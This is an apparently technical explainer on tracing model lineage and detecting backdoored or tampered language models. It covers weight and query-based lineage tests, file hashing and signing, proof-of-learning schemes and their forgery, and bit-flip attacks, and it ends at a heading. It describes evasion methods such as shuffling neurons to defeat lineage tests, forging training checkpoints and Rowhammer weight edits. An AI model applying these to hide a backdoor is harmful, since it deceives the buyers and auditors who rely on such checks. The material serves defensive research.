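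A lineage test can expose a false label, such as when a seller advertises a fine-tune of an obscure model as a version of a famous one. It can also identify models derived from a bad one. If investigators discover a backdoor in a popular base model, its fine-tunes may have inherited the backdoor, and some of their owners may not say, or even know, which base they used. A signed record of a model's origin, where one exists, is more direct evidence than a lineage test.

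Descent from a trusted model does not show that a suspect model is safe. If an attacker downloads a public model and fine-tunes a backdoor into it, the result is still a descendant of that model, and a lineage test should identify it as one. A good lineage test gives the same result before and after fine-tuning, so its designers try to make it insensitive to the changes that a tampering detector is meant to find.

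The test result also depends on how independence is defined. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if their training started from independent random weights. By this definition, two models trained on identical data from different random starts are independent, and a model that learned only from another model's answers is independent of that model. A search for descendants based on this definition would miss a model that picked up a hidden preference from a teacher in another model family, as some did in the phantom-transfer experiments.

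### Shuffling the neurons

The neurons in a layer can come in any order, which classifiers of weight statistics have to handle. Zhu's test uses this property, because a fine-tune mostly keeps the neuron order of its base, while similar neurons in two independently trained models would share positions only by chance.

The test measures how similar the two models' weights are, position by position. It then shuffles the neurons of one model at random, adjusting the neighbouring matrices so that the model still computes the same function, and measures the similarity again. After *T* shuffles, the p-value is

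*p* = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (*T* + 1).

Suppose a base model has three neurons with weights (5, 1), (0, 4) and (2, 0), and the suspect model has (5, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 0). In the original order, the squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The other five orders give 24, 38, 54, 56 and 58. If the models were unrelated, each of the six orders would be equally likely to give the smallest total, so the p-value is 1/6, the lowest possible with three neurons. A layer with thousands of neurons has too many orders to try them all, so the test uses a random sample of them. If none of 99 random shuffles matches the suspect as well as the original order does, the p-value is 1/100.

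The p-value is exact because a shuffled model is as likely a result of training as the original. This requires that the random starting weights be drawn the same way for every neuron position and that the training program treat every neuron alike. Ordinary training programs do, but one that set each neuron's learning rate according to its position would not. The calculation requires no assumptions about the other model, so a developer can test someone else's model without trusting its maker.

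The tester can make as many comparison models as they want by shuffling, without training any, whereas Khilar's trigger detector required newly trained clean models.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 69 related pairs and 141 unrelated ones. With 99 shuffles, every related pair got the lowest possible p-value, 0.01. The unrelated pairs' p-values were spread evenly, as they should be. Earlier researchers had dismissed the distance between two models' weights as unreliable, because some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones. Comparing each pair's distance with the distances measured after shuffling seems to remove this problem.

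### Smaller p-values

A p-value of 0.01 is too weak for finding descendants of a backdoored model in a large model library, because false alarms would far outnumber real descendants. A permutation test would need about a million shuffles per model to reach a p-value of one in a million.

A faster version of the test needs no shuffling. It compares every neuron in a layer of one model with every neuron in the same layer of the other, and finds the one-to-one matching that makes the pairs as similar as possible. If the models are related, neuron 1 should usually match neuron 1, neuron 2 should match neuron 2, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how nearly this is true. For *h* neurons, it is

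*r* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the positions of neuron *i* and its match. Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the matching is perfect except that neurons 4 and 5 have changed places. The squared differences add up to 2, so *r* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders do this well, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

For thousands of neurons, the test uses a standard formula instead of counting orders. It then combines the layers' p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.05 each give a combined p-value of 0.017. This method is valid because the neurons in each layer can be shuffled separately, so the layers' results are independent if the models are unrelated.

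All 69 related pairs now had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that ordinary software can store. The standard formula is an approximation, so the exact values are unreliable, but the gap between related and unrelated pairs is very large. The pairs included Llemma, a mathematical model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

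The two matching tests did not falsely identify two models as related when they were trained separately in the same way on the same data. Zhu's team trained two 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, and compared them at four points in training. The p-values from the two tests ranged from 0.12 to 0.82.

### When someone has disguised the model

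Shuffling a stolen model's neurons defeats this test without changing the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test for suspect models that may have been disguised or may have a different architecture from the original.

It relies on a kind of layer that many language models use. Each neuron in the layer has one row of weights in a "gate" matrix *G* and another in an "up" matrix *U*. For an input *x*, the layer computes

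*D*(*σ*(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, *σ* is a fixed function applied to each entry, and *D* is a third matrix. Someone who reorders the rows of *G* has to reorder the rows of *U* in the same way, or the layer will multiply the wrong numbers together.

The tester runs both models on the same text and matches their neurons twice, once by the gate matrix's activations and once by the up matrix's, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Suppose a thief has rearranged four neurons, so that the matches for neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 are now in positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. This order has zero correlation with the original, so the earlier test would find nothing. But both matchings come out as 3, 1, 4, 2, so their correlation with each other is 1.

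This test does not give an exact p-value. In the earlier test, shuffling one model showed what similarity to expect by chance. Here, shuffling that model's neurons changes both matchings in the same way and leaves their agreement unchanged, so it can't be used to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance. The two matchings might also agree slightly in unrelated models, because training adjusts a neuron's gate and up weights together.

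The evidence that this rarely happens is empirical. Scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, while every related pair scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. However, the 141 pairs reuse the same 21 models, so they provide fewer than 141 independent checks.

Zhu's team tested the method on disguised models by altering Llama 2 and two of its fine-tunes in ways that left their outputs unchanged, including rotating the activations. The order-based tests gave these models p-values between 0.24 and 0.86, no different from those of unrelated models. HuRef, an earlier method that compares products of weight matrices, had scored the fine-tunes at 0.99 or higher before they were disguised, where 1 is a perfect match, but scored the disguised models between 0.03 and 0.16, about the same as unrelated ones. The new test still identified all three disguised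 models.

The team also took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 gated feed-forward layers in turn with a wider one trained from scratch to imitate it. The weakest result was still a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, from a replacement that imitated its original badly. These are good results against a fairly determined thief, but they don't cover every disguise, because the team replaced only one layer at a time and only conjectures that the gate and up matrices cannot be reordered separately.

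### Tracing individual layers

The matching test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so it can show how someone assembled a model. Meta had said it made the small models Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B (removing parts of it and training the rest further). Zhu and colleagues used the test to work out which parts Meta had kept.

Llama 3.1-8B has 32 blocks of layers and Llama 3.2-3B has 28, so there are 896 pairs of blocks to compare. The team counted a pair as a match if its score was below 0.0001. If the scores behave like p-values, that threshold should produce fewer than one false match across all 896 pairs.

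Every block of the 3B model matched exactly one block of the 8B model, in the original order. The four unmatched blocks of the 8B model were numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta had apparently removed every sixth block from the 11th onwards. Within the first block, it had cut the number of neurons from 14,336 to 8,192, and the neurons it kept were spread throughout the layer.

The 1B model was harder to trace. Thirteen of its 16 blocks had a match, but blocks 12, 13 and 14 did not. The pattern of the other matches suggests that these three came from blocks 24, 27 and 30 of the larger model. If so, pruning and further training had changed them too much for the test to match.

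Testing layers separately also guards against a misleading overall result. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid that took some of its weights from Mistral-7B. In the first block, one attention matrix matched Mistral's with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, but the gate and up matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72. A single result like the first would dominate any combined score and make the whole model look like a descendant. A buyer who wants to know whether a model is a fine-tune of Mistral should therefore check that all its layers match, since someone could copy a few layers from a trusted model into another.

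Even a match in every layer doesn't show which model was derived from the other. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 share a base model, and the test can't distinguish them from a model and its own fine-tune. If one of them has a backdoor, the match doesn't show that the other inherited it.

### Comparing answers with those of unrelated models

All of these tests require the weights of both models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test for a suspect that the public can only query. It sends the same short random prompts to the suspect *g* and a possible parent *f* and records the next token each one considers most likely. For *T* prompts, the similarity is

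*μ* = (number of prompts on which *f* and *g* give the same token) / *T*.

The tester chooses prompts without an obvious continuation, because almost any two models would agree on how to continue a prompt like "To be or not to". Unrelated models still agree fairly often, so the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models known not to be its ancestors. To pass the test, the possible parent must agree with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

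Suppose that, on 1,000 prompts, the suspect's output agrees with the possible parent's 600 times and with those of three controls 550, 500 and 450 times. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.012 for the closest control and far smaller ones for the others. Because making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. All three pass, so the tester declares a match. With the same percentages on only 200 prompts, the p-value for the closest control would be about 0.16, and the result would be inconclusive.

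Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights each, taken from the public library Hugging Face. The candidate parents were all the base models in the collection. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct (precision), and it identified the right parent for 80–90% of the derived models (recall).

On the collection of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56% to 77% but reduced precision from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test detects smaller differences in similarity, and some of these are real but unrelated to descent.

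The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. Two medical models may agree unusually often because both specialise in medicine, and a tester who compares them only with general models could wrongly conclude that they share a lineage.

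Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found an example of such a mistake. The research group EleutherAI separately trained two models called Pythia-1.4b, one on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two models gave the same next token on 80% of prompts, while one fine-tune of the first model agreed with it on only 77%. Against Nikolić's controls, the two independent models would get a p-value of about 0.00001. A p-value from this test is evidence about whether two models are more alike than the controls are, and a tester can't read it as the probability of a false accusation.

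Checking one declared parent is easier than choosing among dozens, and precision on this task was close to 100% in Nikolić's tests. The team needed only about 500 prompts instead of 3,000 when it chose ones on which the known models tend to disagree, but prompts chosen this way no longer satisfy the assumptions behind the p-values. The team did not test the method against someone who deliberately alters a model's answers to hide its origin.

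### Traces of the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid control models by using the random order of the parent's training data, which has no influence on an unrelated model. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new.

The tester takes a sample of the parent's training examples *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, with the times *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ at which the parent read them. She asks how probable the suspect considers each example and calculates the rank correlation between

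log *p*(*x*ᵢ) − log *p*₀(*x*ᵢ) and *t*ᵢ,

where *p* is the suspect's probability and *p*₀ is that of an unrelated reference model. Subtracting the reference removes most of the variation that arises because some sentences are easier to predict than others. If the suspect descends from the parent, it should find the later examples a little more probable than the earlier ones.

If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model has no connection with that training run, every order was equally likely, so the expected correlation is zero. As in the shuffled-neuron test, this gives p-values that are valid whatever the data contain. Two models trained on the same text in different orders don't produce false alarms, whereas they did when the test compared their answers.

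The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 is only one standard deviation from zero and could easily be chance. With a million, the same correlation is ten standard deviations from zero, and the p-value is below 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi's team tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers have published their training data in order. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three Pythia fine-tunes showed little or no sign of their origin, but they had also become much worse than their base at predicting ordinary text. Six models unrelated to the Pythia data orders had p-values above 0.1.

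The test also showed that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model many researchers use, was mislabeled. According to its documentation, EleutherAI trained it on the dataset with duplicates removed. The model showed no correlation with the order of that dataset (*p* = 0.91), but a very strong one with the order of the original dataset (*p* ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). The error was probably accidental, but anyone who had used the model to study the effect of removing duplicates would have drawn conclusions from the wrong data.

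A match identifies a training order, which more than one model may share. Pythia models of different sizes, trained separately, all match the same order, so the test can link a suspect model to the Pythia family but can't identify which member it was derived from.

The trace can survive a lot of further training. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens. A later version still did after another 2.3 trillion, although detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries. The researchers estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, which would have cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. If a company's service returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from the answers. In a test on OLMo, one answer to each of three million prompts gave a p-value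 of 0.00016.

A tester can sometimes work from text the suspect model has written, without access to the model itself. One method counts the phrases that the text shares with earlier and later parts of the parent's training data, but it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the parent's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original parent assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. For very small models, 320 tokens were enough, but few people other than the parent's developer could afford to retrain a large one this way.

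The main obstacle is that the tester needs the training data and its order, which most buyers of a model will never see. The model's developer can run the test privately. Kuditipudi's team suggests that developers who can't publish all their data could disclose the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What the tester needs | What has to be true | Exact p-value? | Resistance to disguise |
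|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, neuron order | Weights of both models, which must share a design | Training treated all neurons alike | Yes | Shuffling the neurons defeats it |
| Zhu, matched activations | Weights of both models | Unrelated models' matchings agree only by chance | No | Survived rearranged weights and the replacement of single layers |
| Nikolić | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and controls | Controls show how alike unrelated models are | No | Rearranging the weights has no effect, but altered answers might |
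| Kuditipudi | The suspect's probabilities or answers, and the parent's ordered training data | The parent's developer shuffled the data | Yes | Rearranging the weights has no effect, but very heavy fine-tuning can hide the trace |

A buyer who has downloaded both the suspect model and its declared base is in the best position. She can run Zhu's order-based test and rely on its p-value. If it finds no connection, she can try the matching test in case somebody has rearranged the weights. A customer who can only query the suspect model can only compare the models' answers, unless she also has the parent's training data. For her, a positive result justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

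*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises Nikolić's method for naming only the most similar model, without a rigorous guarantee that it is the right one. It proposes returning a set of possible ancestors with a statistical guarantee. This would suit an investigator tracing a backdoor, who can examine several candidates but doesn't want to miss the real source. *Stemma* (2026) also queries the suspect model, and reports separating related from unrelated models more clearly than existing methods do.

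Other tests compare the models' internal activity. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how attention shifts between paired prompts, on the hypothesis that these shifts survive fine-tuning and other common changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that individual activation values in two models may not correspond, which is why many earlier methods compare only overall similarity. It instead tracks how each model's computation develops, and finds that this development is similar in derived models and their source but different in other model families.

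## Hashes, signatures and records of training

A lineage test infers a model's origin from statistics of its weights or answers. Publishers can give buyers firmer evidence by recording exactly what they released. A buyer can then check whether her copy is identical to the original without choosing a threshold, and with almost no chance of error.

### Hashing a weight file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, the usual choice for model files, produces a 256-bit digest, which is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It works through the file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running result, so every bit of the file affects the digest. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest. The SHA-256 digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3,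 but with a full stop added to the sentence, it begins with ef537f25.

A user checks a download by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one. An altered file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching, and nobody knows a practical way to construct one that matches. Comparing hashes would therefore detect Tanveer's edit to 0.0002% of Phi-2's weights as reliably as a change to all of them.

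A hash detects harmless changes as reliably as harmful ones. Saving the weights with fewer digits produces a new digest, and so does an honest fine-tune. Digests also don't show how much two files differ, so they can't replace subtracting one model's weights from the other's. But a defender who follows Microsoft's advice to compare each checkpoint with its declared base can use a digest to confirm that she has the real base model before subtracting it.

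### Signatures and manifests

*Caleta* (2026) describes a tool for checking local models and notes that the comparison is only as secure as the source of the expected digest. If a website shows the digest beside the file, an attacker who takes over the account can replace both. A digital signature makes this attack harder by tying the digest to a secret that only the publisher holds.

In RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. The publisher turns the digest *h* into a signature

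*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone can then check that *s*ᵉ mod *n* equals the digest of the file they received. With *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a digest of 4 gives the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the user's check gives 16³ mod 33 = 4. If an attacker changes the file and its digest becomes 5, the old signature no longer fits, and making a new one requires *d*. Anyone could work out *d* here by factoring 33, but real keys use an *n* of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor.

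A model usually consists of several files, and changing any of them can change its behaviour. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format in which the publisher lists every file with its digest and signs the list, called a manifest. The manifest can cover the weights, the settings, the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) and datasets.

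Many publishers sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates, the files that arrange a user's message before the model processes it. Signing all the files together and checking them whenever the model runs would stop the attack. This defense is rare on public model hubs, where people treat templates as code that anyone may edit.

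### What a match proves

A valid signature proves that a file is identical to the one the key's owner signed, but not that the signed file was clean. Whether a signature helps therefore depends on when and where the attacker acts.

| What the attacker does | Does checking the signature expose it? |
|---|---|
| Poisons the training data | No |
| Edits the weights before the publisher signs them | No |
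| Edits the weights on a server after the publisher signs them | Yes |
| Uploads a tampered copy under a similar name and signs it | Only if the user checks who signed it |
| Takes over the publisher's signing account | No, though a public log may reveal the extra signature |
| Changes a file that the manifest leaves out | No |
| Changes the weights in memory after the check | No |

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft said an attacker could carry out its Lazarus attack through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A signature reliably catches the edit only when the storage system is compromised, and only if the publisher signed the model before storing it.

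### Changes after loading

A program normally checks a model's files and then copies the weights into memory, where they can still change. Faults and radiation occasionally flip a bit. An attacker who can run a program on the same machine may also be able to flip bits deliberately. In a technique called Rowhammer, the program accesses certain rows of memory so fast that it disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows.

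Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the remaining digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.504, which makes no noticeable difference. Flipping the highest exponent bit instead changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably ruin every answer. Random faults therefore tend to be either harmless or obvious. An attacker who wants a backdoor has to find bit flips with a more specific effect.

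Error-correcting memory, which is standard in servers, typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two, but three or more may go undetected.

The defender can also hash the weights again while the model is in use. This takes 16 seconds for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights at a gigabyte a second. The software may rearrange or convert the weights when it loads them, so she needs to compute the reference digest from memory right after a verified load. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes running integrity checks on the graphics processor, where the weights already are.

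Another kind of check runs during the computation itself. For a matrix *W*, the defender chooses a list of numbers *r* and stores the product *r*ᵀ*W* in advance. For every input *x*, the result should satisfy

*r*ᵀ(*Wx*) = (*r*ᵀ*W*)*x*.

Suppose *W* has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and *r* is (1, 1), so the stored product is (3, 3). The input (1, 1) gives outputs of 4 and 2, which add up to 6. This matches the dot product of the stored product and the input. If someone flips the sign of the 2 in the matrix, the outputs become 4 and −2, which add up to 2 instead of 6, so the check fails.

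This check adds only about 0.05% to the number of multiplications for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. With *r* = (1, 1), an attacker could raise one weight and lower another in the same column by the same amount, and the sum would stay the same. Choosing *r* at random and keeping it secret prevents that. The check has to tolerate small rounding errors, so a small enough change passes. None of these checks help if the attacker controls the machine and can alter the checking program.

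### How publishers sign models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Publishers can use their own keys, but the project recommends Sigstore, a free service that saves them from guarding a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure:

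1. The publisher's training software proves its identity through an existing login service.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and expires after a short time.
3. The software signs the model, and a public log stores the signature and certificate.
4. The user checks the signature, the log entry and the identity of the signer, even after the certificate has expired.

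The log makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a tampered model in the company's name unnoticed, but someone at the company has to watch the log for signatures the company didn't authorise.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity. Such a signature would let users check that a model came from Meta's account, for example, but not how Meta trained it.

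Signing was very rare on Hugging Face before these tools existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits (recorded changes to a model's files) from 2023. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of them, but only 296 had valid signatures, about one in 6,800 commits. The researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed because Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys.

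Maven Central, a library of Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of files there had one, although about a quarter of those signatures were invalid. Requiring signatures, or adding them automatically as Kaggle did, would probably increase their use far more than offering publishers better signing software.

### Signing the training data

A dataset's collector can also sign a manifest that lists the digest of every document. This is especially useful when the collector publishes only a list of web addresses, because whoever controls a page can change it after the collector has looked at it, and the digest exposes the change. But the digest does not expose poisoning that was already in a document when the collector hashed it.

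The manifest does not have to reveal the documents. The collector can hash the digests in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one digest remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, has about 30 levels for a billion documents. To prove that one document is in the dataset, the collector discloses that document and about 30 digests. Anyone can then use them to recompute the final digest.

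*Sentry* (2025) argues that users should check datasets and models at every stage, because an attacker can attack at any of them. But a signed dataset and a signed model don't prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* says that current practice lacks an efficient way to link the two. Linking them requires evidence about the training itself.

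### Why replaying a training run gives different weights

Checking a model by running the training again and comparing digests is expensive, and the digests would almost never match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run.

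The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each step starts from the slightly different weights left by the previous one. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured this growth in *Proof-of-Learning* by retraining a small image classifier with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. They scaled the distances so that two models trained independently from different starting weights would be 1 apart. The retrained model was about 0.001 from the original after one step and 0.955 from it after the whole run.

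Software settings that fix the order of operations reduced the final distance to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. For a larger classifier, they did not reduce the distance. A verifier who replays training therefore has to work in short stretches and accept approximate matches.

### Proof of learning

Jia and colleagues built a scheme for recording training, mainly so that developers could prove they had trained a model rather than stolen it. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, along with the order of the data, digests of the data and the training settings. The developer then encrypts this record for the verifier and signs it, and can publish it with a timestamp.

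The verifier first tests whether the initial weights look random, to catch a thief who passes off a stolen model's weights as a random starting point. If the developer began with an existing model, the record must also include a proof for that model, so a company that fine-tunes a base model depends on that model's developer having kept a proof.

The verifier then measures how much the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints and, for each pass through the data, replays the *Q* intervals with the largest changes. She starts from a saved checkpoint *W*ₜ, repeats the *k* steps and compares her result *W*′ₜ₊ₖ with the next one in the record. The interval passes if

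distance(*W*′ₜ₊ₖ, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ *δ*,

where the tolerance *δ* has to be larger than the differences caused by rounding. If one pass takes 390 steps, the developer saves a checkpoint every 39, and the verifier replays one interval per pass, she repeats a tenth of the training.

For a defender looking for tampering, a sound proof would confirm which data produced the weights. She could then search that data for poison.

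### Forged proofs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) soon disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. In their main attack, the forger starts with the finished model and invents closely spaced checkpoints on a straight line leading to it. The forger then alters the training examples slightly so that training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier replays the training from one checkpoint, the resulting weights are close enough to the next checkpoint to pass. If the line has length 1 and the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.1, twenty intervals of 0.05 would all pass.

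Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included everyone who proposed the original scheme, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that Zhang's attack worked only if the verifier allowed long intervals and a large tolerance. On one set of photographs, Zhang's team had used intervals of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%. The attack failed when Fang and colleagues reduced these to 10 steps and 1%.

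But Fang's team also devised attacks that worked under many different settings, at a fraction of the cost of earlier ones. These exploit two features of the scheme:

- **The tolerance.** A forger can hide false steps within the differences that the verifier has to allow for rounding.
- **The choice of intervals.** The verifier replays the largest changes, so a forger who controls the sizes can steer her towards intervals that will pass.

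A verifier can fix the second problem by choosing intervals at random. The first is harder to fix because nobody has a precise model of how rounding errors affect training. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

### Checking a claimed list of data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme for checking whether a developer trained a model on the declared data and nothing else. The scheme also uses checkpoints, but most of its tests run the saved models without repeating any training. Like Kuditipudi's lineage test, these tests rely on a model's stronger memory of recent training examples.

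For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, memorisation is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on text held out of training) − (loss on *d*),

where the loss is low when the model predicts the text well. Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.2, and the loss on a certain document falls from 3.2 to 3.0 between two checkpoints. Its memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the developer used it in that interval. Across a whole interval, the average rise was largest for the text that the model had just trained on. Invented checkpoints, such as those on Zhang's straight line, lack this pattern.

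A verifier can use the same measurements to check whether a developer skipped some of the declared data. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out documents have a rise in memorisation below it, and only 2% of documents used in training do. If the developer skipped half of an interval's documents, about 6% of all the documents in that interval should fall below the threshold, halfway between 2% and 10%. Dividing 6% by 10% gives 0.6, an upper estimate of the share skipped. A high estimate doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, but the verifier can use it to choose which intervals to replay.

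Choi and colleagues also require the developer to generate the starting weights and data order from a random seed computed by hashing the entire dataset, so the developer can't choose convenient ones. Changing one bit of one document gives a completely different order, so a forger can't adjust the examples to produce a chosen change in the weights.

### How small an undeclared addition shows up

The memorisation tests can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have it and so can't measure the model's loss on it. To detect such data, she has to replay the training interval in which the developer used it.

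Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They saved 18 checkpoints, one about every 490 million tokens. In one interval between checkpoints, they secretly added either 5% more data as program code or 50% more of the same kind of web text. Both additions caused unusually large weight changes, and replaying the interval confirmed them.

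These were the only amounts tested, so the limit could be lower. But 5% of an interval is about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, because it doesn't address small additions of data or small edits to the weights. A developer could also hide a larger addition by leaving out the same amount of declared data, so that the weights change by a normal amount. The test for skipped data is meant to catch this.

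The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training if the verifier samples 1% of the data. Replaying each of the 18 intervals takes about another 5.6% of the training computation. The verifier also needs hardware similar to the developer's and access to the developer's data, weights and code. The scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance and so can't hash it before training starts.

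### Newer ways to verify training

*OVIG* (2026) also treats exact replay as impractical and compares gradients instead of final weights. A gradient comes from a single step, so rounding errors have little time to build up. The verifier still needs a tolerance, which OVIG sets from measurements of honest runs. The verifier saves computation by auditing only some of the evidence.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its training record before the customer chooses which intervals to replay, so the company can't prepare honest results for those intervals alone. The customer uses measurements logged during training to spread the checks over different kinds of interval.

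A genuine training record does not prove that the developer delivered the model it describes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) therefore computes a short summary of the delivered weights, hashes it and looks for the same hash in the training record. It also checks that the record came from approved software and replays a random sample of updates.

Sampling reduces the computation needed for verification, but it is more likely to catch large frauds than small ones. If an attacker tampered with one interval out of 1,000, a verifier who replays ten at random has a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require replaying 950 intervals, which takes nearly as much computation as the original training. Cryptographic proofs could confirm every step without a replay, but OVIG's review of the field describes them as still too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

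Reinforcement learning needs records made during training. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses a hash chain, in which each entry's digest also covers the digest before it:

*h*ₜ = hash(*h*ₜ₋₁, entry *t*).

The method links the record's entries in a hash chain, so changing an old entry changes every later digest. It also replays the model's recorded actions to check that the simulated environment responds the same way. Together, these checks show that nobody altered the record afterwards and that the recorded events could have happened, but not that the claimed training procedure produced them. Someone who writes a consistent but false record from the start would pass both checks.

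## What theory says can and cannot be detected

A defender may have only the weights to examine, because training records can be false and many buyers never receive them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no practical test of the weights can reveal a backdoor. Their proofs assume an attacker who controls more than the training data, and an attacker who can only poison data is more limited.

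### Two meanings of "undetectable"

A theorem about detection compares two ways of making a model, one honest and one that plants a backdoor. A test takes a model made in one of these ways and classifies it as honest or tampered. If the test flags a share *d* of the tampered models and a share *f* of the honest ones, its advantage is *d* − *f*. A test with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and one with an advantage of 1 is always right.

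Cryptographers call a backdoor computationally undetectable if every efficient test's advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones shrinks towards zero as the model grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An exhaustive search might still find the backdoor, but it would take far too long. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited time has almost no advantage. The largest advantage any test could have is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models.

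If this distance is 0.1, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of tampered models. In the library of a million models, 100 of them tampered with, the test would raise at most 11 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

Both definitions concern what a test can detect by comparing a model with the models that honest training might have produced. They do not limit a defender who can check the model file against a digest of the honest version.

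### Backdoors that questions cannot reveal

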